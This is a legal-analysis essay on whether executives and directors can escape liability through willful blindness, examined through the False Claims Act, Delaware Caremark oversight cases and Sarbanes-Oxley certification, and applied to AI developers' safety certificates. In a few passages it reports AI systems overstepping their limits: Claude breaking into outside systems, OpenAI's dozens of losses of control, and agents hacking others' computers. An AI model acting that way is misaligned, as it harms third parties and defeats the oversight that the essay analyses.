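She is willfully blind, and she would be liable under a law that requires knowledge as well as under the False Claims Act. The table changes one fact at a time. In every version, the certificate is false and the jurors know exactly what she was thinking.

| What changes | Law that requires knowledge | False Claims Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Liable | Liable |
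| She thinks there is only a one in four chance that the manager is right | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
| She cancels because the reviewers have to deal with a security emergency | Doubtful | Probably liable |
| Nobody had planned a review, and she doesn't order one | Courts could differ | Probably liable |
| She asks the partner's chief executive, who denies it, and she believes him | Not liable | Probably not liable |
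| The manager tells her the day after she signs | Not liable | Not liable for that certificate |
| The manager never tells her, and she suspects nothing | Not liable | Probably not liable |

If she cancelled the review because of a security emergency, she still thinks the certificate is probably false, which would be enough for knowledge under the Model Penal Code. But *Global-Tech* seems to require that she cancelled it to avoid learning the truth, and she didn't. Under the False Claims Act, her reason for cancelling hardly matters, because the emergency didn't force her to sign and she could have written that the review was still outstanding.

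When there is no review to cancel, it is unclear whether an executive has taken the "deliberate actions" that *Global-Tech* requires. The Second Circuit held in *United States v. Goffer* (2013), an insider-trading case, that *Global-Tech* had not changed its law on conscious avoidance. In *United States v. Fofanah*, a later case in the same court, one judge argued that avoidance is "a requisite state of mind" and doesn't need any affirmative act. On that view, an executive who decides not to order a review because she fears the result is as wilfully blind as one who cancels it. A defence lawyer would answer that the Supreme Court required actions. A company that wants its executives to stay ignorant may therefore be safer never scheduling reviews than cancelling them.

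The phone call to the partner resembles Spurr's defence, and it works only if she believes his answer. If she calls because she is sure he will deny it, she is using him much as Pentalpha used its lawyer.

In the last version she no longer suspects anything, so she is no longer liable. The justices in *SuperValu* left open whether the False Claims Act might also cover a risk so obvious that she should have seen it. Otherwise it matters little that a competent executive would have asked, or even that the way she runs the company keeps her ignorant. If she told her staff years ago to take problems with partners to the legal department and never to her, an export regulator might call that self-blinding. But under *Global-Tech*, a prosecutor would have to show that she believed this particular fact was highly probable, and she has never heard of the experimental model.

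Some gaps in what AI developers can see raise the same problem. An executive who certifies that no customer on Amazon's Bedrock service has ever misused Claude is probably reckless, since with so many customers, at least one very likely has. If she certifies the same thing about one named hospital, she may have no reason for doubt. She knows equally little in both cases, but a prosecutor would have little basis for a case over the hospital certificate.

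The doctrine can therefore make certificates only somewhat more reliable. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 companies, 128 of the 928 signed certificates were false, and 120 of those came from executives who did not know. Suppose that 20 of the 120 had suspected something was wrong and deliberately avoided finding out, and that fear of liability made all 20 investigate and then refuse to sign. The share of false certificates would fall from 13.8% to about 11.9%. The other 100 executives would still sign, because they never suspected anything and so were not willfully blind.

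## Do directors and officers have a duty to find out?

In the 1,000-company example, most of the false certificates came from executives who had never suspected a problem, so they were not willfully blind. Delaware company law comes closer to covering these executives. It requires directors and senior managers to try to set up ways of hearing about serious problems, and they can be personally liable for not trying, even if they knew nothing about the problem that hurt the company. Courts seldom hold anyone liable, because they also require a finding of bad faith.

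Roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are Delaware corporations, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026). Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are also Delaware corporations.

### Caremark and Stone

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to catch employees breaking the law. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery read that ruling narrowly in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Prosecutors had accused Caremark, a health-care company, of paying doctors to refer patients, and it settled with governments and private insurers for more than $260 million. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff responsible.

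Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that brings senior managers and the board timely, accurate information. They can decide how detailed the system should be, and they don't have to know everything. They are liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. He admitted this was a demanding test for liability but thought it probably benefited shareholders, since a rule stricter on directors might scare good people away from boards. He considered the claims against Caremark's directors extremely weak.

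In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court approved Allen's test and held that directors can be liable if they fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they have a system and consciously fail to monitor it. Lawyers often call the second kind of claim a red-flags claim, because the usual accusation is that directors ignored warnings. In either case, the directors must have known that they weren't doing their job.

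Willful blindness requires a different kind of knowledge than a breach of the duty of oversight. Under *Global-Tech*, a prosecutor has to show that an executive believed a particular fact was highly probable, while under the first *Caremark* route, a shareholder can win by showing that directors knew they had made no effort to learn about facts of that kind. The chief executive who told her staff years ago never to tell her about problems with partners, and so never heard about the experimental model, probably isn't willfully blind, but she might have breached her duty of oversight.

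*Stone* shows how far an honest attempt protects directors. AmSouth, an Alabama bank, paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff had failed to report suspicious activity, including that of two men running a Ponzi scheme. At least one employee had suspected one of the men in 2000. Federal regulators concluded that the board's oversight of the bank's anti-money-laundering programme was inadequate. The directors still won because they had tried to build a system that would keep them informed, even though it had failed to do so. It included a compliance department with 19 professionals, a yearly presentation from the officer in charge and a board committee that reviewed the programme every quarter.

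Bad faith also matters because many Delaware companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but can't legally excuse them for bad faith. Shareholders who can prove only carelessness will therefore usually get nothing from the directors.

### What Blue Bell's board never discussed

The first successful appeal of this kind to draw wide attention was *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in the Delaware Supreme Court. It concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker that recalled all its products in 2015 after an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in which three people died. The opinion gives the shareholder's account of what happened before the recall, and the judges had to accept that account as true at that stage of the case.

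Inspectors had been finding faults at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into ice cream cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers received these reports, but the board's minutes don't mention them. The directors met on 29 January 2014, just after an outside laboratory had twice reported listeria at the Oklahoma plant, and the minutes record no discussion of it. In September a manager told them that an outside sanitation audit "went well". That was the only time food safety came up at a board meeting before the recalls began.

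On 13 February 2015, Texas officials notified Blue Bell that they had found listeria in its samples. The board met six days later and didn't discuss it. The directors first discussed the problem at the end of the month, two days after the company had started a limited recall, and then left the response to management.

The directors pointed out in their defence that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, paid for outside testing and audits, and underwent regular government inspections. Managers also reported to the board on operations. The trial judge accepted this as a monitoring system and dismissed the case. The Supreme Court reversed because this compliance work kept managers informed but didn't require them to tell the directors anything. No board committee was responsible for food safety, and the directors had set aside no regular time to discuss it. The judges wrote that food safety was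 "essential and mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and that making no effort to hear about it could amount to bad faith.

A Blue Bell director could have sincerely certified in December 2014 that the board knew of no serious food safety problem, because managers had passed on good news and withheld bad news. The director could have cited the September audit as evidence.

AI developers also have plenty of compliance work below board level, such as safety teams, outside evaluators and published test results. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns that a patchwork of oversight at the operations level isn't enough, and that even well-governed companies may lack the minimum reporting to the board. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) compares Blue Bell to any company that increasingly operates through AI agents and has nothing in place to bring the agents' risks to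 the directors' attention. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks on having a board risk committee responsible for AI safety. OpenAI's framework and that of Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90%, and the other ten scored 25% or less. Some of those ten companies may have such a committee without mentioning it in their frameworks.

### Two boards that had heard a warning

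Later in 2019, the Court of Chancery allowed a red-flags claim to proceed against the directors of Clovis Oncology, which had no drugs on the market and high hopes for one lung cancer treatment. Under the rules of its clinical trial, a patient counted as responding only if a later scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk. Managers published a higher success rate that included unconfirmed responses. According to the complaint, the directors had received reports that showed the difference and did nothing. An AI developer's directors would be in a similar position if they knew of 80 incidents while the company told the public there had been only a handful.

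The 2021 Boeing case involved both routes. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The judge found it reasonable to infer from the complaint that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss safety, and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem.

David Calhoun, a senior Boeing director, told reporters that the board met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the aircraft. The complaint alleged that both claims were false. The judge thought the statements helped to show that the directors knew what they should have been doing. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

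### Officers, including the one who signs

Certificates usually come from officers, the executives who run a company from day to day. In 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery issued the first Delaware decision to hold explicitly that officers owe a duty of oversight, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself.

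Laster reasoned that boards meet perhaps six to ten times a year and depend on officers for information. Officers must therefore try in good faith to set up information systems in their own areas, and must either deal with warning signs or report them upward. An officer is generally responsible only for her own area, but she can't ignore credible information that the company is breaking the law, even if the problem lies outside that area. Officers, like directors, are liable only if they acted in bad faith.

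An AI executive who suspects that a partner is running an unapproved model would therefore have to act on the suspicion or report it, as well as avoid signing a false certificate. If OpenAI had been an ordinary company, the same duty would have applied to managers who knew about the unapproved GPT-4 test in India and didn't tell its independent directors. But a non-profit ran OpenAI at the time, and the non-profit had no shareholders who could have sued.

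The shareholders lost the McDonald's case. On 1 March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings by hiring consultants, changing company policies and setting up a hotline for employees. He thought it didn't matter whether these steps had solved the problem, because directors only have to make a good-faith effort. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023) dismissed the claim against Fairhurst the same day, because the claim belonged to the company and the shareholders had no remaining grounds for arguing that the directors couldn't decide fairly whether to pursue it. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) says the dismissal raises questions about how much weight the January ruling carries.

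### SolarWinds: a bad risk, but no broken law

In 2020 SolarWinds, a software company, discovered that hackers had planted malicious code in an update it had sent to thousands of customers. Shareholders alleged that for more than two years before the attack, the full board had received no report on cybersecurity, although two of its committees were responsible for the subject. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in September 2022, as Weinstein, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk*, report. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal the following year. (The federal securities regulator's case against SolarWinds was separate.)

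Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock distinguished between breaking the law and taking a business risk. SolarWinds' directors may have supervised cybersecurity poorly, but the shareholders hadn't shown that the directors let the company violate any law. Oversight claims that survive a motion to dismiss have generally involved violations of laws or regulations, according to Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim*. Glasscock also doubted whether an attack by malicious outsiders has "a sufficient nexus" to the board (quoted in King & Spalding's *Chancery Court Decision Illuminates Contours of Director Oversight Liability*).

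If foreign hackers stole an AI developer's model weights, its directors would cite the SolarWinds case in their defense. The case would help them less if the developer's own AI agents had broken into someone else's computers, because the attacker would be the company's product.

### Does SB 53 turn a promise into law?

Before 2026, a developer's safety framework was mostly a voluntary promise, and directors who let it lapse could have called that a business decision. California can now penalise a large developer for not following its own framework, so ignoring the framework breaks the law, and directors can't knowingly allow that even if it is profitable. For a company whose main product is frontier models, the rules on catastrophic risk are arguably as central as food safety was to Blue Bell. If so, its directors must at least try to find out whether the company is following its framework.

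Recent writers support parts of this argument. Jenner & Block's *Evolving Caremark Duties Related to Cybersecurity Risks* draws the same lesson about security from SolarWinds, that directors should make sure somebody oversees compliance where binding rules apply. In March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenager. Gadinis (2026) argues that after such a verdict a board can't dismiss consumer safety as ordinary business risk, so it has to monitor it. A statute with penalties seems a firmer basis for a duty to monitor than one jury's verdict.

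SB 53 also affects what directors are likely to know. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the frameworks must cover the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries them out. A board that ignored those practices might therefore be neglecting part of the framework itself. Employees can report concerns anonymously, and a large developer must share those reports with its directors at least quarterly. Abrams (2025), who handles claims for an insurer of company directors, expects the resulting records to be used in *Caremark* suits. Her employer has a commercial interest in such suits, but the mechanism is plausible, because a director who has received a complaint can't easily say that nobody warned her.

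The closest test so far was a shareholder suit against directors and officers of Facebook, now Meta. The shareholders sought $8 billion, accusing them of letting the company violate a federal order on its handling of users' data, which it had agreed to in 2012. Like a safety framework under SB 53, the order gave legal force to a company's commitments about its own conduct. The case was perhaps the first *Caremark* trial involving a director of a public company, according to Yehonatan Shiman in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* archive. The trial opened on 16 July 2025 and the parties settled the next day, so the court never decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

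Pierluigi Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the idea that AI lowers the standard for holding directors liable. He argues that a board can't consciously disregard a warning that never reaches it, and that holding directors liable for missing one would turn *Caremark* into a rule against negligence. But he thinks directors must respond to signs that the monitoring has stopped working, such as a fall in the number of alerts, which can be as worrying as a rise.

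Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits this distinction. Nothing made public suggests that its directors had any warning before July that Claude had broken into outside systems. In August the company learned that its first search had missed an incident, which gave it reason to doubt the search as well as the model. Anthropic then searched far more widely, which would probably satisfy the test Laster applied to McDonald's directors. A board that kept relying on the same kind of search would have been in a weaker position.

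Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* takes a stricter view of companies that build self-improving AI without adequate monitoring. Because monitoring is expensive, the paper treats going without it as a deliberate economic decision, which makes bad faith easier to argue. But every monitoring budget is a deliberate decision, and Allen left the level of detail to the directors' judgement. The argument is strongest where a board approved almost no monitoring, or knew that what it had approved couldn't do the job.

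A bigger weakness in the argument from SB 53 is that developers write their own frameworks. Blue Bell couldn't rewrite federal food safety rules, but an AI developer can replace a firm promise with one to act "as appropriate", which leaves its directors with less to monitor. The argument is also less persuasive for Alphabet or Amazon, where frontier models are one business among many. But Laster has ruled that a red-flags claim doesn't have to concern a mission-critical risk, so directors of those companies couldn't safely ignore a warning either.

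No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk as of mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), so the table gives predictions. In each row, a large Delaware developer announces that it put every model through the tests in its framework, but staff had skipped the tests for one model, and the company later loses a great deal of money as a result.

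| What the directors did | Likely fate of a shareholder's claim |
| --- | --- |
| Never asked for any report on the framework | Might survive, as Blue Bell's did |
| Set up a safety committee with quarterly reports, but staff left out the skipped tests | Dismissed, as in AmSouth's case |
| Read for a year that staff were skipping tests, and did nothing | Good chance of surviving |
| Read the same reports and hired outside reviewers, who failed to fix the problem | Dismissed, as at McDonald's |
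| Approved skipping the tests to release the model sooner, knowing the framework required them | Strong, as a claim that they knowingly broke the law |

The public announcement is equally false in every row. The duty gives directors a reason to set up a committee and read its reports, which should make some false statements less likely. But once they have done that, they face little personal liability if the reports are wrong.

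### Who can sue, and with what evidence

An oversight claim belongs to the company, because the company suffered the loss. A shareholder who brings the claim is suing on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. Since directors normally decide whether a company sues, the shareholder must first ask them to sue or explain why asking would be futile. To show futility, she needs specific facts suggesting that at least half the board couldn't decide impartially, for example because those directors might be liable themselves.

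She has to supply those facts before she can demand documents or question witnesses in the lawsuit. Delaware judges therefore tell shareholders to begin with a separate request for the company's books and records, as Blue Bell's shareholder did. In that case, the gaps in the minutes mattered as much as their contents. *Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) observes that the board's records are both the plaintiff's main evidence and the company's main defense. This gives boards a reason to put safety on the agenda every quarter and record the discussion. Such minutes are evidence that the directors asked questions, but not that the answers were accurate.

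In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the range of company records that shareholders can inspect. The statute now lists them, and they are mainly formal records such as minutes and the materials directors received for their decisions. To get emails or internal messages, a shareholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential.

Blue Bell's shareholder might well have succeeded under the new rules too, because the minutes showed that the board had been silent and government inspectors had described what was wrong at the plants. Nobody inspects AI developers in this way. The evidence that managers knew about a rogue deployment would probably be in chat messages, monitoring logs and test transcripts, which shareholders now have more trouble getting. OpenAI's shareholders might learn from board minutes how many of its 80 or more losses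 of control the directors had heard about, but they would be less likely to learn which managers had known and kept quiet.

The new wording might also protect a board that ignored a warning. If the directors received a whistleblower's report and did nothing about it, the company could argue that they hadn't received the report in connection with any decision, so shareholders have no right to see it.

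### Texas and founder control

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas has much less case law on directors' oversight, and in May 2025 it made it harder for shareholders to bring derivative suits, in which they sue on a company's behalf. A publicly traded company can now set a minimum stake for bringing these suits, as high as 3% of its shares. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% minimum would be $30 billion, which would rule out nearly everyone except a founder and a few large institutions.

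Under the same Texas statute, a shareholder of a listed company has to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. It is unclear whether a board that never set up a reporting system has done any of these things. Directors who knew that their company was ignoring its SB 53 framework probably have, so the argument that SB 53 turns promises into law may matter even more in Texas than in Delaware. Shareholders would have trouble proving what the directors knew, because emails and text messages don't count as company records for inspection unless they put a corporate decision into effect.

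A board is less likely to ask awkward questions when a founder controls the company. Blue Bell was similar, since the Kruse family had run it for most of a century. Paul Kruse was both chairman and chief executive in 2016 when, after the listeria outbreak, the directors voted to split the two jobs. He threatened to resign as chief executive, and they reversed the decision.

The same loyalty can help a shareholder get to court. Blue Bell's shareholder had to raise doubt about the impartiality of directors holding eight of the board's 15 votes, and the trial judge thought he had done so for only seven. The Supreme Court added W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the Kruses, because it doubted he could decide impartially whether to sue Paul Kruse. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. Directors who owe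 their careers to an AI company's founder might face the same doubt.

Some developers have tried to create an outside check on the board. Stelling and colleagues mention Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. The trustees can replace directors who don't ask enough questions, but they still need a way to learn what those directors failed to ask.

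### Whom the duty protects

Directors and officers owe the duty of oversight to the company and its shareholders. The Blue Bell lawsuit was therefore about shareholders' losses from the outbreak, even though the company's ice cream had killed three people. A regulator who relied on a developer's false certificate can't sue for a breach of this duty, and neither can someone harmed by the undisclosed model.

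Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. This gives the directors more freedom to put safety ahead of profit, but the public can't sue to enforce the balancing requirement, because Delaware reserves that right for shareholders with a large enough stake.

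Shareholders are also limited to recovering what the company lost. A false certificate may win the company a contract, and the company loses nothing as long as nobody discovers that the certificate is false. Blue Bell's shareholder sued after a recall, Boeing's after two crashes, and AmSouth's after a $50 million settlement made the problem public.

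## What happened when executives had to certify company accounts?

In July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company, including AI developers such as Alphabet and Meta, to sign two certificates about the company's reports to investors. Silberfarb (2003) explained in *Justifying Punishment for White-Collar Crime* that under the old law a prudent officer could "shield himself from accounting information" to avoid liability. He expected the certificates to end that excuse, because officers would have to read and verify what they signed. The evidence from more than twenty years of certificates is mixed.

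### Section 302: vouching for the controls

Section 302 of the act (in Title 15 of the U.S. Code) lists what each officer must certify in every quarterly and annual report. The table shows, for each item, whether an officer who had heard nothing about a fraud could honestly certify it. Internal controls are the checks a company uses to keep its records accurate.

| What the officer certifies | Could an ignorant officer sign honestly? |
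| --- | --- |
| She has reviewed the report | Yes, if she read it |
| Based on her knowledge, it contains no material untruth or misleading omission | Yes |
| Based on her knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition | Yes |
| She is responsible for internal controls, and designed them so that people in the company and its subsidiaries make material information known to her | Only if she did that work |
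| She has evaluated the controls within the past 90 days and reported her conclusions | Only if she did that work |
| She has told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in them | Probably, if her evaluation found none |
| She has reported any significant changes to the controls since then | Only if she kept track of them |

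The statements about the accounts resemble the Claude tick-box with "I believe" in front, so a sincere officer can sign them even if her staff are hiding problems from her. The statements about controls don't have that qualifier. An officer may not know whether the revenue is real, but she knows whether she set up and tested a system for reporting problems to her.

This requirement covers some people whom the doctrine of willful blindness misses, such as the AI executive who told her staff never to report problems with partners to her. If those problems could matter to investors, she couldn't honestly certify that she had designed controls to keep her informed of them.

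The SEC wrote the exact wording of the certificate. In it, "disclosure controls" means the procedures that bring important information, financial or not, to the officers who sign. Officers can certify that other people designed these controls under their supervision. That is realistic at a large company, but it lets a chief executive sign after approving a system she hasn't studied. She also evaluates the system herself. A well-designed system can still fail, as AmSouth's did, without making her certificate false.

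### Section 906: prison for those who knew

Section 906 is a criminal provision that requires a much shorter certificate. *Memorandum Opinion*, a 2004 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama in the HealthSouth case, quotes it in full. The officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting law and "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's finances. An officer who signs knowing that the report does not meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer does so willfully, the maximums are 20 years and $5 million.

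Under section 906, the officer states that the accounts are right, without the qualifier "based on my knowledge", but she commits no crime unless she knew they were wrong. A chief executive who built no controls and heard of no errors would be making a false statement in her section 302 certificate but would commit no crime under section 906. Silberfarb thought a willfully blind officer could go to prison for ten years, and the Supreme Court's later reasoning in *Global-Tech* supports him. Recklessness is not enough for a conviction. A law review comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, argued for criminalizing it too, but Congress has not changed the mental state that the section requires.

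### HealthSouth

Richard Scrushy founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Birmingham, Alabama. By 1996, its executives were having staff enter false figures in the books to inflate its earnings. Prosecutors eventually put the fake revenue at about $2.7 billion. *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions* (Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, 2005) cites press reports that the auditor, Ernst & Young, missed the fraud because executives had created false ledgers.

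In August 2002, HealthSouth's chief executive, Richard Scrushy, and his finance chief swore that the company's latest annual report contained no materially false statements. They did so under an SEC order issued shortly before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The SEC later alleged that the report overstated pre-tax income by at least 4,700%.

The SEC began investigating that autumn, after HealthSouth announced that a change in Medicare billing would cut its annual earnings by $175 million. In March 2003 the SEC sued Scrushy, and the company fired him. All five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. According to the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Scrushy v. Tucker* (2011), at least 15 senior executives pleaded guilty in total, and HealthSouth's shares fell to 11 cents.

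A grand jury indicted Scrushy in October 2003 on 85 counts, making him the first chief executive to face charges under Sarbanes-Oxley. A revised indictment in 2004 had 58 counts, including three of willful false certification. His lawyers argued that section 906 was unconstitutionally vague and that it made officers criminals for signing long reports that others had written.

Judge Karon Bowdre rejected the argument in November 2004, but her ruling made the trial harder for the prosecutors. They had defended the statute partly by arguing that it was difficult to violate. They said Scrushy would have violated it only if he knew the report was materially false, knew the law forbade certifying it, and had "the specific intent to violate the law". Bowdre called this a fair summary and promised to hold the prosecutors to it.

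The trial began in January 2005. The five finance chiefs testified against Scrushy. He did not testify, but his lawyers said he had relied on his subordinates and known nothing about the fraud. One of the five, William Owens, had secretly recorded Scrushy for the FBI. On the tapes, Scrushy warned Owens about the consequences of going public, mentioned Sarbanes-Oxley and asked whether Owens was wearing a wire, but he never referred directly to fraud.

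By the end of the trial, 36 counts remained, only one of them for false certification. The jurors acquitted him on all 36 on 28 June 2005, the 21st day of deliberations.

It is hard to say how much section 906 contributed to this. Timothy Hoeffner, a defence lawyer quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, pointed out that jurors who believed Scrushy knew of the fraud would naturally have convicted him of false certification. Another lawyer, Steven Smith, blamed the number of charges and a 37-page verdict form. Even with the certificate, the case depended mainly on whether jurors believed five confessed criminals who hoped for lighter sentences. The jurors in Ebbers's trial had faced a similar question a few months earlier and convicted him, without any certification charge.

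### The same denial in a civil court

Scrushy did testify when HealthSouth's shareholders sued him on the company's behalf in an Alabama state court. Alabama Public Radio's *Scrushy ordered to pay $2.8 billion* (2009) reports that he said he had known nothing about the fraud. Both sides agreed that the accounts had been false and that the crucial issue was whether Scrushy knew of the fraud "or intentionally disregarded his responsibilities".

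In June 2009, Judge Allwin Horn, sitting without a jury, concluded that Scrushy had known about the fraud and taken part in it since the summer of 1996. He added that, in any event, Scrushy had breached his duty of loyalty by consciously disregarding his responsibilities. Delaware law governed that duty because HealthSouth was a Delaware corporation. Conscious disregard is the kind of bad faith that *Stone v. Ritter* requires.

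Horn put the damages at $3.115 billion. He then subtracted $239 million for judgments against other defendants, leaving $2.876 billion, according to The D&O Diary's *The $3 Billion Man and Other Web Notes* (2009). The Supreme Court of Alabama upheld the judgment in 2011. HealthSouth was unlikely to collect all of it. A shareholders' lawyer quoted by Claims Journal (2009) said Scrushy had earned more than $226 million from the start of the fraud until he left, and Scrushy's own lawyer said the judgment was more than he could ever have.

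The verdicts are compatible. The prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Scrushy knew, while the shareholders had to show only that he more likely than not knew. The shareholders could also have won without proving that he knew.

### How many executives have prosecutors convicted?

The most useful count comes from a federal task force on corporate fraud, which published its results on its fifth anniversary in 2007. Plourd, a journalist who summarized them that year, reports 1,236 convictions, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 finance chiefs. Only three of the finance chiefs, about 6%, were convicted of directly violating Sarbanes-Oxley. At least one HealthSouth finance chief, Weston Smith, had pleaded guilty to false certification.

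Some of the violations in that count may have concerned parts of the act other than the certificates, and Plourd gives no matching figure for chief executives. The count also leaves out a few famous cases, such as those of the finance chiefs of Enron and WorldCom, because a different team handled them. There doesn't seem to be a complete official count for the years since.

Prosecutors have little reason to use section 906. If they can prove that an executive knew the accounts were false, they can usually convict her of ordinary fraud, under statutes more familiar to judges and juries. If they can't prove it, they can't convict her under section 906 either. Prosecutors have also become more cautious about complex financial cases. A law firm's blog post, *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley Teeth* (2012), cites someone it names only as Cardona, who told the Wall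 Street Journal that the acquittal of two Bear Stearns fund managers in 2009 had made the government doubt whether it could persuade juries in such cases.

### The SEC's unused rule

The SEC can sue over a false section 302 certificate under its Rule 13a-14, and it doesn't have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. But for years it was unclear whether the rule covered false certificates. In the SEC's case against Angelo Mozilo, the former head of the mortgage lender Countrywide, a federal judge in California ruled that a false certificate was not an independent violation of the rule, though failing to sign a certificate apparently was. Naked Capitalism's *More on the Lack of Criminal Prosecutions* (2011) quotes the order.

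The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, rejected that reading in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016). The SEC had accused Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, the chief executive and finance chief of the water treatment company Basin Water, of reporting revenue from sales that weren't genuine. The judges held that the SEC can sue officers who certify false reports. But the majority declined to decide what mental state the rule requires, as Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose "Misconduct" Triggers SOX 304 Disgorgement* notes. Judge Carlos Bea, who wrote separately, would have required knowledge or at least recklessness. That standard would cover the same three of the five tick-box executives as the False Claims Act does.

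Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, argue that the rule also covers negligence, so it would apply to an executive who never thought to check. They counted fewer than two dozen SEC actions against chief executives and finance chiefs under the rule from 2020 to 2024, according to their summary of the paper (*Unflexed Muscle*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). In 2023 and 2024 alone, the SEC brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds.

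If 4,000 companies file four reports a year and two officers certify each one, they sign 160,000 section 302 certificates in five years. Two dozen cases would be about one for every 6,700 certificates.

Steinberg and Steinberg found no case in which the SEC had sued an officer solely for a negligent certificate, and apparently only one solely for a knowingly false one. In nearly every other case, the SEC added the certification charge to a fraud lawsuit. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) found that the cases involved fraud or significant accounting irregularities, and that the SEC seemed uninterested in technical inaccuracies. Most of the officers sued ran small companies, and almost none were at S&P 500 companies.

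Accounting enforcement has since become even rarer. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counts 10 accounting and auditing actions of any kind in 2025, down 68% in a year. A change of leadership at the SEC explains part of the drop, but CFO Brew's *What's driving the precipitous drops in enforcement activity at the SEC* (2026) reports, citing one of the count's authors, that the effect was much bigger than in earlier transitions.

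Steinberg and Steinberg conclude that the SEC's inaction harms investors. Their data can't establish this because they counted lawsuits, not false certificates. Officers may have taken more care because they feared being sued, even if no lawsuit came. But given the record, an officer at a large company now has little reason to fear a lawsuit over a careless signature.

### Taking back the pay of executives who did nothing wrong

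Liability under Section 304 of the act depends much less on what an executive knew. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonuses they received in the 12 months after the faulty report was published, along with any profits from selling the company's shares in that time.

The section doesn't specify whose misconduct counts. In *Jensen*, the Ninth Circuit held that the company's misconduct is enough, even if the two officers did nothing wrong themselves. The SEC had already acted on that view against Maynard Jenkins, former chief executive of the car-parts chain CSK Auto. It never accused him of taking part in the fraud there, but in 2011 he agreed to return $2.8 million.

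Scrushy lost money in the same way before any civil court had decided what he knew. In January 2006, six months after his acquittal, the Alabama trial court ordered him to return $47.8 million in bonuses for 1997 to 2002, plus interest. HealthSouth had actually made losses in those years, so there were no profits to pay the bonuses from. In Delaware, shareholders challenged a deal in which he repaid a $25 million loan from the company with shares at an inflated price. Quimbee's *In Re HealthSouth Corp. Shareholders Litigation* recounts his argument that whether he had actual knowledge was genuinely disputed. The judge ruled for the shareholders without a trial because Scrushy had gained unfairly whether he knew or not.

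Rules like these remove some of the reward for staying ignorant. An executive who avoids bad news may escape prison, but she can't keep a bonus earned on false figures. Since 2023, stock exchanges have also had to require listed companies to recover executives' excess bonus pay after a correction, even if there was no misconduct. These rules only work if the company discovers the error and corrects its accounts.

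### Why a signature doesn't prove fraud in private suits

Investors who lose money often sue the officers who certified the accounts. Courts have generally held that investors can't sue for a breach of section 302 or 906, so they have to sue for securities fraud. A 1995 law requires them to set out facts supporting a "strong inference" that the defendant acted with the required state of mind, usually at least recklessness. They must do this before they can demand internal documents.

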